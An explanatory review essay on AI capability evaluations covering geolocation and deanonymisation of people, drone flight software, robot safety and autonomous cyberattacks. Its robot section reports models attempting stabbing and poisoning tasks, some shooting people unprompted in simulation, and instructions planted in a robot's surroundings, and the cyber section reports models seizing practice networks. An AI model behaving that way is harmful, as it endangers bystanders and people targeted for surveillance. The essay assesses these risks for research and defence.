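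In *GeoGuesser Bench*, about 46% of all attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model had used up its steps or replied that it didn't know. Any guess would have scored something. On a set of 80 other locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the ones it answered. Mao and colleagues warn that each model answered a different subset of locations, possibly the easier ones. Even so, the low overall score mostly reflects how often GPT-5.2 didn't guess, which its developer could change without improving the model's knowledge of geography.

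Tools have mixed effects. With web search, Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, from 2,016 to 3,999, because it stopped giving up, but Gemini 3.5 Flash spent its steps searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds. Guidance on how to reason can also help. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Mission* that models' accuracy was often low in absolute terms. However, a framework that led the models through the reasoning step by step placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km and won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games.

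Finally, a system may already have the test photos, or closely related ones, in its data. Many specialised geolocation systems search a large collection of photos with known locations for similar pictures. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 75% of the photos in one popular Flickr test set came from photographers who also had pictures in the collection, and 12% of the test photos were themselves in it. A system could therefore do well by matching a test photo to other photos by the same photographer.

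Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers' pictures from the collection. The share of photos that the best specialised system placed within 1 km of the correct location fell from 33% to 12%. As a control, they instead removed only the duplicated test photos and then random pictures until the collection was equally small, and the system still placed 25% within 1 km. With the photographers' pictures removed, two general-purpose models that don't use the collection, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, rose to first and second place, with 24% and 17%. Older rankings therefore understated the risk from general models compared with specialised ones, at least for people whose photos aren't already in a database.

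General models may also have memorised some Flickr photos during training, and their developers don't publish the training data. Anthropic checked for this with photos taken after its models' training data ended and got a similar distribution of results, so I expect memorisation explains little of the 24%.

Newer models aren't always better at locating photos. Bellingcat repeated its trial in August 2025 with 24 models and 20 of its staff's holiday photos, and GIJN republished the results. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had by then removed from the menu. Most older models had named the right country for a photo of a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes, but GPT-5's more expensive versions chose France. Only Google's AI Mode, the best tool overall, named the town. Luo and colleagues found the opposite, with GPT-5 well ahead of o4-mini at its medium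 setting. Bellingcat's 20 photos are too few to settle which model is better, and the two teams used different settings.

### Locating people from what they write

*A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) notes that geotagged posts are rare on most platforms, so researchers who study public opinion often infer location from the text. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) does this for Reddit, using what people write, which communities they join and when they post. It infers location only to the level of a US state or world region, and its terms of use forbid identifying anyone.

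Anthropic tested whether models could get much closer than that. The researchers used a public collection of geotagged tweets from 2010, replaced the usernames with pseudonyms, and kept 1,697 people with a clear home location, meaning the small area from which they tweeted most. Each model read one week of a person's tweets and could use a restricted search tool. A monitor blocked any search that contained a person's pseudonym or a run of words copied from a tweet.

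Median errors on text ranged from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 at 26.4 km. Always guessing New York City would have given a median error of 727 km. The models are much closer together on text than on photos, so locating people from text no longer requires the best model.

At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 people, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic looked at how:

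- 95 people had mentioned something explicit, such as a student hall, a street or a named venue;
- 17 gave themselves away through dialect, local radio, transit lines, sports teams and the like;
- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, where the model named the centre of a city and the person happened to live there.

Without the lucky guesses, the share is 6.6%, and any single model would have found fewer. Text seems to reveal the city well but the street poorly, unless the writer names the street.

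The tweets had been public for 16 years, so Anthropic also checked whether models had memorised them. It gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and none did better than always guessing New York. Anthropic suspects that the restrictions on searching limited how well the models did. The models regularly tried to identify people in order to locate them. In one case, two models took a surname from a tweet in memory of someone's grandmother and searched family records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but it was about 90 km from where the person lived.

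### Linking accounts and naming their owners

A person with one account under their own name and another under a pseudonym relies on nobody connecting the two. Anthropic tested whether models could connect such accounts in 200 artificial cases set in invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A model wrote the posts of fictional people on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The models being tested had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an intelligence service.

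Mythos Preview did best at both tasks. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts in the easy and medium cases, but fell behind when there was more noise and the fictional people were more careful. The posts contained repetitive, unnatural phrasing, so Anthropic treats the results as a comparison of models, not a measure of how they would do on real accounts.

The clearest practical result is that Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment of a typical case, about 37,000 words, in about 11 minutes. An analyst would need an estimated 2.5 hours just to read that much. No analyst did the task, so the test can't show whether a person would have been more accurate.

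Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 real users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent web search and a summary of what each user had written. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of \$1 to \$4 each.

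People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Judging by the researchers' manual checks, the agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists.

They also tried to find the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the system set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of these people, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. In another test, they split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts. With 90% of its matches right, the system reconnected the accounts of 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

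In the LinkedIn test every person really did have an account to find. Usually many won't. If a fraction $\pi$ of the people searched for have a matching account, the share of matches that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, T}{\pi\, T + \pi\, M + (1-\pi)\, F},$$

where $T$ is the chance of finding the right account when there is one, $M$ is the chance of picking a wrong one instead, and $F$ is the chance of naming somebody when there is no right answer. Take $T = 0.45$ and $M = F = 0.005$ (invented numbers, but not far from the LinkedIn result). If everyone has an account, 99% of matches are right. If only one person in a hundred does, this falls to 47%. An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that a system could keep 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, and still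 find about 9% of those who did.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how much identifying people from text depends on web search. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of those five were open-weight. With search switched off, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Cutting off a model's web access therefore wouldn't protect people who are well documented online.

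The models' confidence ratings were also a useful guide to whether their answers were correct. For six of the configurations, 18% to 45% of all the names the models proposed were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those they marked as high-confidence.

Wen and Li also tested all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true rate is unknown because nobody outside Anthropic can confirm who the interviewees were. But the difference between 3.4% and 48% is a good reason not to apply the higher figure to ordinary people.

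Hiding names protects people surprisingly little. Wen and Li took 143 artificial interviews that at least one configuration had already solved and masked all the named entities that a standard tool could find. At least one configuration still solved 85% of them. A job, a project and a span of years can be enough to identify someone. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, its searches had already found it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports better results from rewriting the revealing passages, though the text lost about a quarter of its usefulness.

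The questions people ask a chatbot can identify them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined services that hide a user's name from the model's provider but not the text of the prompts. The paper's matching system, set to accept 10% of false matches, linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming chats and about 10% of users in a collection of general chats.

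### From a test to a real person

In most of these tests, the people were fictional, had already identified themselves, or were the researchers. This is right, since the alternative is to unmask people who want to stay hidden, but it leaves the success rate against careful people largely unknown.

The photo tests may also understate the danger to someone whose pursuer knows them, because Luo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the person in the picture. The man looking for his former partner knows her friends, her job and her taste in holidays, and probably has more than one photo. A guess 37 km off could be enough for him if he can rule out most of the area himself.

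None of the tests involved tracking anyone live. A photo shows where somebody was when they took it, which may have been years ago, and the text test looked for a person's home, not their current position. Anthropic leaves near-real-time location on a battlefield to future research. No test measured uplift, or harm to the people a model located correctly or to the strangers it wrongly named.

### Journalism, rescue and satellite images

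Even an unreliable guess about where a photo was taken can be very useful to journalists, because they can check it against maps and other pictures before publishing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* found that models were better at identifying where a photo was taken than when, and worst at identifying who took it. A wrong location often led to a wrong date and photographer too. The article concludes that models can offer fact-checkers clues but can't replace them. Bellingcat warns that even the best tools sometimes confidently give the wrong location.

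Rescue teams have less time to check a model's estimate. Grainge and colleagues list disaster response among the benefits of geolocation, but doubt that the models of 2025 were suited to it, because those models did best on pictures full of signs and people and worst on places without distinctive features. Newer models handle plain street scenes better. Even so, a circle with a radius of 37 km covers about 4,300 square kilometres, far too much to search on foot, compared with about three square kilometres for a radius of 1 km.

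Rescuers also need to locate one particular hiker, while an attacker looking for any suitable victim can try a thousand photos and keep only the model's high-confidence answers. The same accuracy is therefore more useful to this kind of attacker than to a rescue team, although nobody has yet tested models on photos from real emergencies.

The photo test scores are weak evidence of how well a model would read a satellite image of a flooded town or a military base. All the tests used pictures taken from roughly eye level, where signposts, shopfronts and licence plates are visible, and almost none of those clues can be seen from above.

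## Tests of software written for drones and robots

A drone following a car needs a program that picks out the car, judges where it is going and steers accordingly, many times a second. Film crews, search teams and armies all want such programs. Writing one takes skill in imagery, spatial reasoning and code, and the engineers who can do it have always been scarce and expensive. In September 2026, Anthropic published three simulated tests of whether a model could do this work, along with its tests on locating people.

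### The three drone tests

In each test, the model gets a written brief and a quadcopter in a simulated world with wind and imperfect sensors. It writes flight software, launches the drone, and then gets the information an engineer would have after a test flight, including the result, the flight path and camera pictures. It revises the program and flies again, up to a total of 12 flights (15 in one of the tests). The scene changes slightly each time so the model can't memorise it, but every model gets the same set of scenes.

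In the first test, the drone had to reach a particular vehicle. Anthropic varied how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it, which gave nine settings. Each model had five trials per setting and 12 launches per trial, for a total of 540 launches.

In the second test, each flight carries three weights to drop on a target. A flight succeeds if the median miss is under five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

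| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Reaching a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Reaching a vehicle, average of nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Dropping on a still target | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
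| Dropping on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |
| Dropping on a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

The third test is navigating a drone with an unreliable satellite signal. The model has 12 flights to develop its program, which then flies five new routes. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 got the drone to its destination, usually to within a metre or two. When the signal dropped out near the end, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five metres, and the two Mythos models were typically just under 30 metres away. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 missed by more than 100 metres. All the models did badly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the drone's true position, and none succeeded in the hardest setting, a long route with several kinds of interference.

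In the vehicle test, no model could reliably reach a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys parked nearby. Painting the vehicle a drab colour cut Opus 5's success rate to 8% and every other model's to zero. At least one model succeeded in every setting of the payload test, but only Opus 5 did so with any regularity in gusty wind.

### Reading the scores

The averages across nine settings are easy to misread. Opus 5's 20% is not the chance that its software would hit a vehicle on a real road, because it depends on how many hard settings Anthropic chose to include. About 48 of its 108 or so hits came in the easiest setting alone. Kimi K3's 15% in that setting amounts to nine hits, which is about all it managed in 540 launches. (One of the published figures for Kimi K3 must be slightly off. Its 1.6% against a moving vehicle means one more hit, and ten hits in 540 would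 be 1.9%.)

The first test also counts every launch, including those a model used to find its mistakes. A model that missed three times and then hit nine times in a row would score 75%, even though its finished program never missed. The navigation test avoids this problem by scoring only flights made after development. A person who wanted working software would care about the finished program, so the vehicle scores probably understate what the better models had achieved by the end of a trial.

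The 60 launches per setting also provide less evidence than 60 independent launches would. All 12 launches in a trial build on the same program, so one bad early decision can ruin all of them. With only five trials, a single failed trial can lower a model's score by up to 20 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two Mythos models, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is far too large for that.

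Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 identified where photos were taken much more accurately than Opus 5 did, but Opus 5 was clearly better at reaching vehicles. Anthropic attributes this mostly to how Opus 5 developed and checked its programs. Strong image recognition and broad world knowledge evidently don't make up for weaker engineering practices, so developers can't use one test of spatial skill to predict results on the others.

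Kimi K3 most needs watching for misuse because it is open-weight. It was far behind at reaching vehicles and useless once the satellite signal failed, but it hit a slowly moving target on 53% of its drop flights. The lag of open-weight models therefore depends heavily on the task. Anthropic expects the gap to close and warns that it "should not be mistaken for safety".

### Whether the scores are a floor

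Anthropic argues that these results are a lower bound on what models can do. The models worked alone, without internet access, complete solutions to build on, or anyone to study the flight data, all of which a motivated person would have. According to Anthropic, the weaker models were held back mostly by mistakes that a human partner could help correct with research and real test flights.

This argument is convincing for software inside the simulator. Another reason to accept it is that a person can pick the best result from several trials. If one trial in five produces a good program and the rest produce nothing, the average score is at most 20%, but someone who runs five trials keeps the good program and throws the others away.

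The results are much less convincing as evidence that the software would work in a real weapon. Anthropic concedes that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware, and its simulator was simpler than the real world in ways that raised some scores and lowered others. The plain graphics made vehicles easier to pick out, because the program had less detail to process. But they also made camouflage more effective, and some real drones carry better cameras than the simulated one. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a score of 80% in the simulator doesn't guarantee any minimum level of performance in the real world.

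The scores also don't establish a minimum uplift, because these tests didn't measure uplift. Anthropic has measured it elsewhere, in a trial where teams programmed a robot dog. A skilled engineer might write the same software without a model, so the model would save them little more than time. A partner who can spot what is wrong with a flight program already has some of the supposedly scarce skill. Anthropic's argument is strongest for people in between, who know enough to recognise a bad flight but couldn't have written the program.

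Anthropic defends simulation partly by saying that its tests separate strong models from weak ones. That is useful, but many tests do the same, including some unrelated to weapons. A better defence is that Anthropic's investigators have found real users getting help with this kind of work. The simulations can then be used to track how the ability changes from one model to the next, where realism matters less.

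Materials and manufacturing remain a constraint, but some components are easier to get than others. Small quadcopters are consumer products, and people have already converted them to drop grenades. Explosives are hard to get, and AI models don't supply them. Software may well be the bottleneck for a group that already has munitions, but it usually won't be for a lone individual.

The scores are also three months old. Anthropic tested its own models and Kimi K3, but none from OpenAI or Google, and both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later. Robot control has improved very fast since then. Playground tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, then to 43% by late November. These benchmarks cover robot arms rather than drones, but it would be surprising if the newest models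 did no better than Opus 5 on Anthropic's tests.

### Language models in charge of robots

Civilian robotics offers some of the hardware evidence that the drone tests lack, but the humanoid test from Artificial Analysis was also a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. With partial credit, Astra scored 71.0 overall, against 57.5 for Fable 5.2 and 53.7 for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without knocking a package out of place, but the models were less reliable at household chores.

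Results on real robots depend on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores on a physical robot arm of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Fable 5.2, which are close enough to the top that the firm is adding harder tasks. The robotics company XDOF ran a harder test, in which models operated a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and its successor, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

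So language models can act in physical space as well as in simulators. But these are slow tabletop tasks in which a robot can look again and retry, which a drone closing on a moving car can't do. Language models also depend on software that others have built. In Anthropic's robotics research, they mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised an already trained controller. Anthropic concluded that current models can't control a humanoid without such a controller.

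Google DeepMind combines the two approaches. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that turns pictures and instructions directly into movements. In the company's laboratory tests on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box, the model's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.

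Google DeepMind also tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands while another model kept track of the job, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, points out that the company didn't publish the number of attempts or how long the trial lasted. A 96% success rate over 50 brackets would be much weaker evidence of reliability than the same rate over 50,000.

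### Whether the robots refuse

A robot that can sort brackets can also do harm with its arms, so it matters whether the model controlling it will refuse a dangerous order. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (May 2025) describes two case studies in which researchers got ordinary models to work out the forces and torques needed for both helpful and harmful physical tasks. The amount of force alone doesn't show which kind of task it is for.

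Models controlling real robots have accepted far less ambiguous orders. In September 2026 the testing group Robocurve published RoboHarm, which gave three AI systems control of a two-armed robot and five hazardous instructions, 20 times each. The instructions included stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed gas on a stove, and mixing two household chemicals that together give off poisonous gas. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that Robocurve used no jailbreaks.

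GPT-6 Astra attempted 97% of the tasks and completed 62% of those, or about 60 of its 100 trials. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20%, attempted the rest and completed 34%. The third system, an open robotics model called MolmoAct2, never refused but completed only 6%, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the test.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. Given the refusal rates, that model must be Fable. Its 20% therefore reflects refusing one instruction every time and the other four never, rather than moderate caution across tasks. MolmoAct2's low score is no more reassuring, because only its clumsiness prevented the harm, and that safeguard disappears as robots improve.

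The doll test is the weakest part of RoboHarm. A model that stabs a doll may have correctly identified it as a toy, and nobody would want a robot that refused to touch toys. That explanation doesn't apply to the gas can or the chemicals, which the models had no obvious reason to treat as harmless. Five instructions are too few to give a general refusal rate, but they are enough to show that refusals learned in conversation don't reliably carry over to a robot.

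*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models almost always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often a household robot would make such mistakes. But the difference between the written and simulated results suggests that a safety test in text can badly overrate a model that will control a robot.

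That matters for the most encouraging result in the field. Google DeepMind released a test called ASIMOV-Jailbreak, made up of hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them. The earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2 had resisted 82%, so the share that got through fell from almost one in five to one in 200. (The score belongs to Argon and not, as is easy to assume, to the new robot model released the same day.)

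Yet *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested Argon and five other leading models on 92 simulated and 13 physical robot tasks, and found generally high rates of harm. Both findings can be true because only some of the tasks involve a harmful request. In others, the danger appears partway through an otherwise harmless job or comes from instructions planted in the robot's surroundings. A model that is good at refusing disguised requests can still fail these other tasks.

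Some models did harm that their instructions hadn't asked for. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) asked models to deliver a package with an armed simulated robot. When a protester blocked the entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20 of 30 runs. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Astra's predecessor had attempted nearly everything in RoboHarm, and Astra may be no better at refusing direct orders, since this test required it only not to shoot when nobody had asked for violence, which is much easier.

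Stalking and domestic abuse raise a different problem, because the person giving the orders may live with the victim. A home robot cannot verify whether a man who asks it to check who is in the bedroom has a right to do so. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes an earlier study that drew some of its harmful tasks from FBI reports of abuse with tracking tags and spy cameras. Every model tested approved at least one command that could have led to serious harm.

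Several researchers have concluded that a robot's safety shouldn't depend on the model's judgement. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for protective layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people. Huang applies this idea by putting a separate decision model between the language model and the robot. The decision model reviews the task first, then each action, and checks again before anything irreversible. This reduced harm for all six models, with little effect on how many tasks were completed or how long they took.

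Such layers suit a delivery robot or a home helper, where the manufacturer controls the software and the person at risk is a bystander or another member of the household. They don't stop someone who builds a weapon, because he chooses what his own drone runs and would leave the layer out. The only refusal that could stop him is a model's refusal to write the program. RoboHarm didn't test that, and a request for code that follows a car is more ambiguous than an order to stab a doll. Anthropic has since added classifiers that block requests for weapons development, and expects them to be imperfect because such requests can be ambiguous.

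### Designing physical objects

There is little evidence on whether models can design dangerous objects, as opposed to the software that steers them. The gearbox that GPT-6 Astra modelled in September was a demonstration that OpenAI chose to show. Williams notes that Astra built it in FreeCAD, a free program that engineers and hobbyists use to design real parts. That makes it more relevant than a drawing, but a gearbox that looks right on screen can still jam or break once somebody makes it.

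On Artificial Analysis's benchmark for building interactive 3D scenes, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1,318 points to Fable 5.2's 1,271. People grade the scenes by eye, without manufacturing anything. A high score therefore reflects spatial skill but doesn't show that a part would fit with other parts or bear a load.

Neither the demonstration nor the benchmark involved firearms, so they support no conclusion about whether AI models help people print guns. Plans for printed guns were already on the internet in 2013. A useful test would have to compare people who had a model with people who had only those plans, and count what each group could make under safe conditions. Until someone runs such a test, any estimate of the marginal risk from AI-designed firearms is a guess. The drone scores are no substitute, because a simulator can show within seconds that a model's software has failed, but not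 that a printed part will crack.

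## Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

An attack on a computer system happens entirely in software, so a simulated attack is much more realistic than a simulated drone flight. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets someone do something the program's owner never meant to allow. An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that takes advantage of the mistake. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch (repair) exists.

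Finding and exploiting software flaws is the clearest case of dual use, because defenders and intruders do mostly the same work. Both search a program for flaws and often write an exploit. The defender reports the flaw to the program's maintainers, using the exploit to convince them it is real, while the intruder uses the exploit to break in. The security company Irregular had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack real products, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting them to the products' makers, but a criminal could have run the same session and kept the results secret.

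### Practice networks and long attacks

A cyber range is a network for practising attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a model a goal on such a network and lets it work through the steps alone. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

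AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model became the first to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The third range, Zero Energy, followed in December.

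| Practice network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

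With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes. A small improvement on each step could also explain it. If all 32 steps had the same chance $p$ of working, the chance of finishing would be $p^{32}$. Finishing 30% of the time would then require a $p$ of 96.3%, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. At 99.7%, the model would finish nine times in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why scores on long attacks can go from almost nothing to almost perfect within a generation or two of models.

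Something like that happened on Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute has built. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the models had to gain administrator control of the research section. In earlier ranges the designers had left a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this time they planted none. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, while both of its successors succeeded in every run they completed. (An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

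*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, compared with 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about \$50. Building a network is a different task from breaking into it, so the five months it took to build the range, which some coverage compared with the five-hour run, are a poor benchmark. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

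The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it succeeds reliably against this one network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results don't show how often it would succeed against a different one.

Irregular's tests cover more targets. On 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier. Because Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the tiers are at best a rough guide to difficulty for a model. In a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them, and its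 average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

Writing an exploit for a known software flaw now seems easier for AI models than finding a new flaw. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on it.

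### Defences the ranges lack

The Last Ones test had no active defenders and little defensive software, and it did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Models also started with access to the network. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

Zero Energy was much better protected, with automated security software on its computers and a separate machine for administrators. It still differed from a real company's network in several ways, which Zorz sets out:

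- No person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it clashed with the simulation.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment.

The last difference cuts both ways, since a smaller network is easier to find one's way around but also has fewer ways in.

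A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to work to reach. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, according to the institute, the models effectively started with an attacker's foothold, although they had no passwords. The next version of the range will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold.

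That head start could matter a lot. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, Mythos took control of a network every time it had a stolen employee login. Without one, Mythos was the only model that still got in, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. As the title suggests, the ranking of the models in that test is fragile.

The most important gap in the ranges is the lack of defenders, because avoiding notice is a separate skill. Irregular tested that skill separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, although it had improved on everything else. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The newest models have therefore improved least at what the ranges don't test, and their perfect scores on Zero Energy probably overstate how well they would do against a company with a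 competent security team.

In other respects the scores are too low. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, a model's score depends on how much computing the tester pays for. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. The institute also did not measure how much a model could help a skilled human attacker. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results show what the models can do, not what the public versions will do when asked.

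### Whether visual skill adds anything

None of these tests compared a model that could see a screen with the same model working from text alone, so they don't measure what visual skill adds to coding skill. In Zero Energy, the models started from a Linux machine, where typed commands are enough for nearly everything.

A model's ability to find and exploit software flaws probably depends mostly on its coding skill. METR, a research non-profit, estimates that software engineering ability doubles about every 4.2 months, and AISI's estimates for cyber ability are close to that. This is weak evidence, since general improvements in models would also make the two trends similar. Visual skill might matter for programs that people can operate only by clicking, such as some factory control panels. Testers could check this by running the same attack twice, once with screenshots and once with a text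 description of the screens.

### A year with 100,000 new flaws

By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 in the public CVE catalogue. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports this figure, a lower count of 97,664, and a total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

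The increase came mainly in the second half of the year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities between January and June, or 1.4% of those published. That implies about 35,000 vulnerabilities were published in those six months, about 200 a day. Reaching 100,222 by mid-November would have taken nearly 480 new vulnerabilities a day from July.

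The share of flaws that were exploited was 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and about 1.4% in November 2026. But the number of exploited flaws is rising, though more slowly than the total number of flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, compared with 224 in 2025.

The share of catalogued flaws that attackers exploit is also an unreliable statistic. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not calculate it, since the total has grown partly because more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers. Attackers have also had little time to use newly published flaws, so a sudden rush of them lowers the share even if attackers eventually use as large a proportion of them as before.

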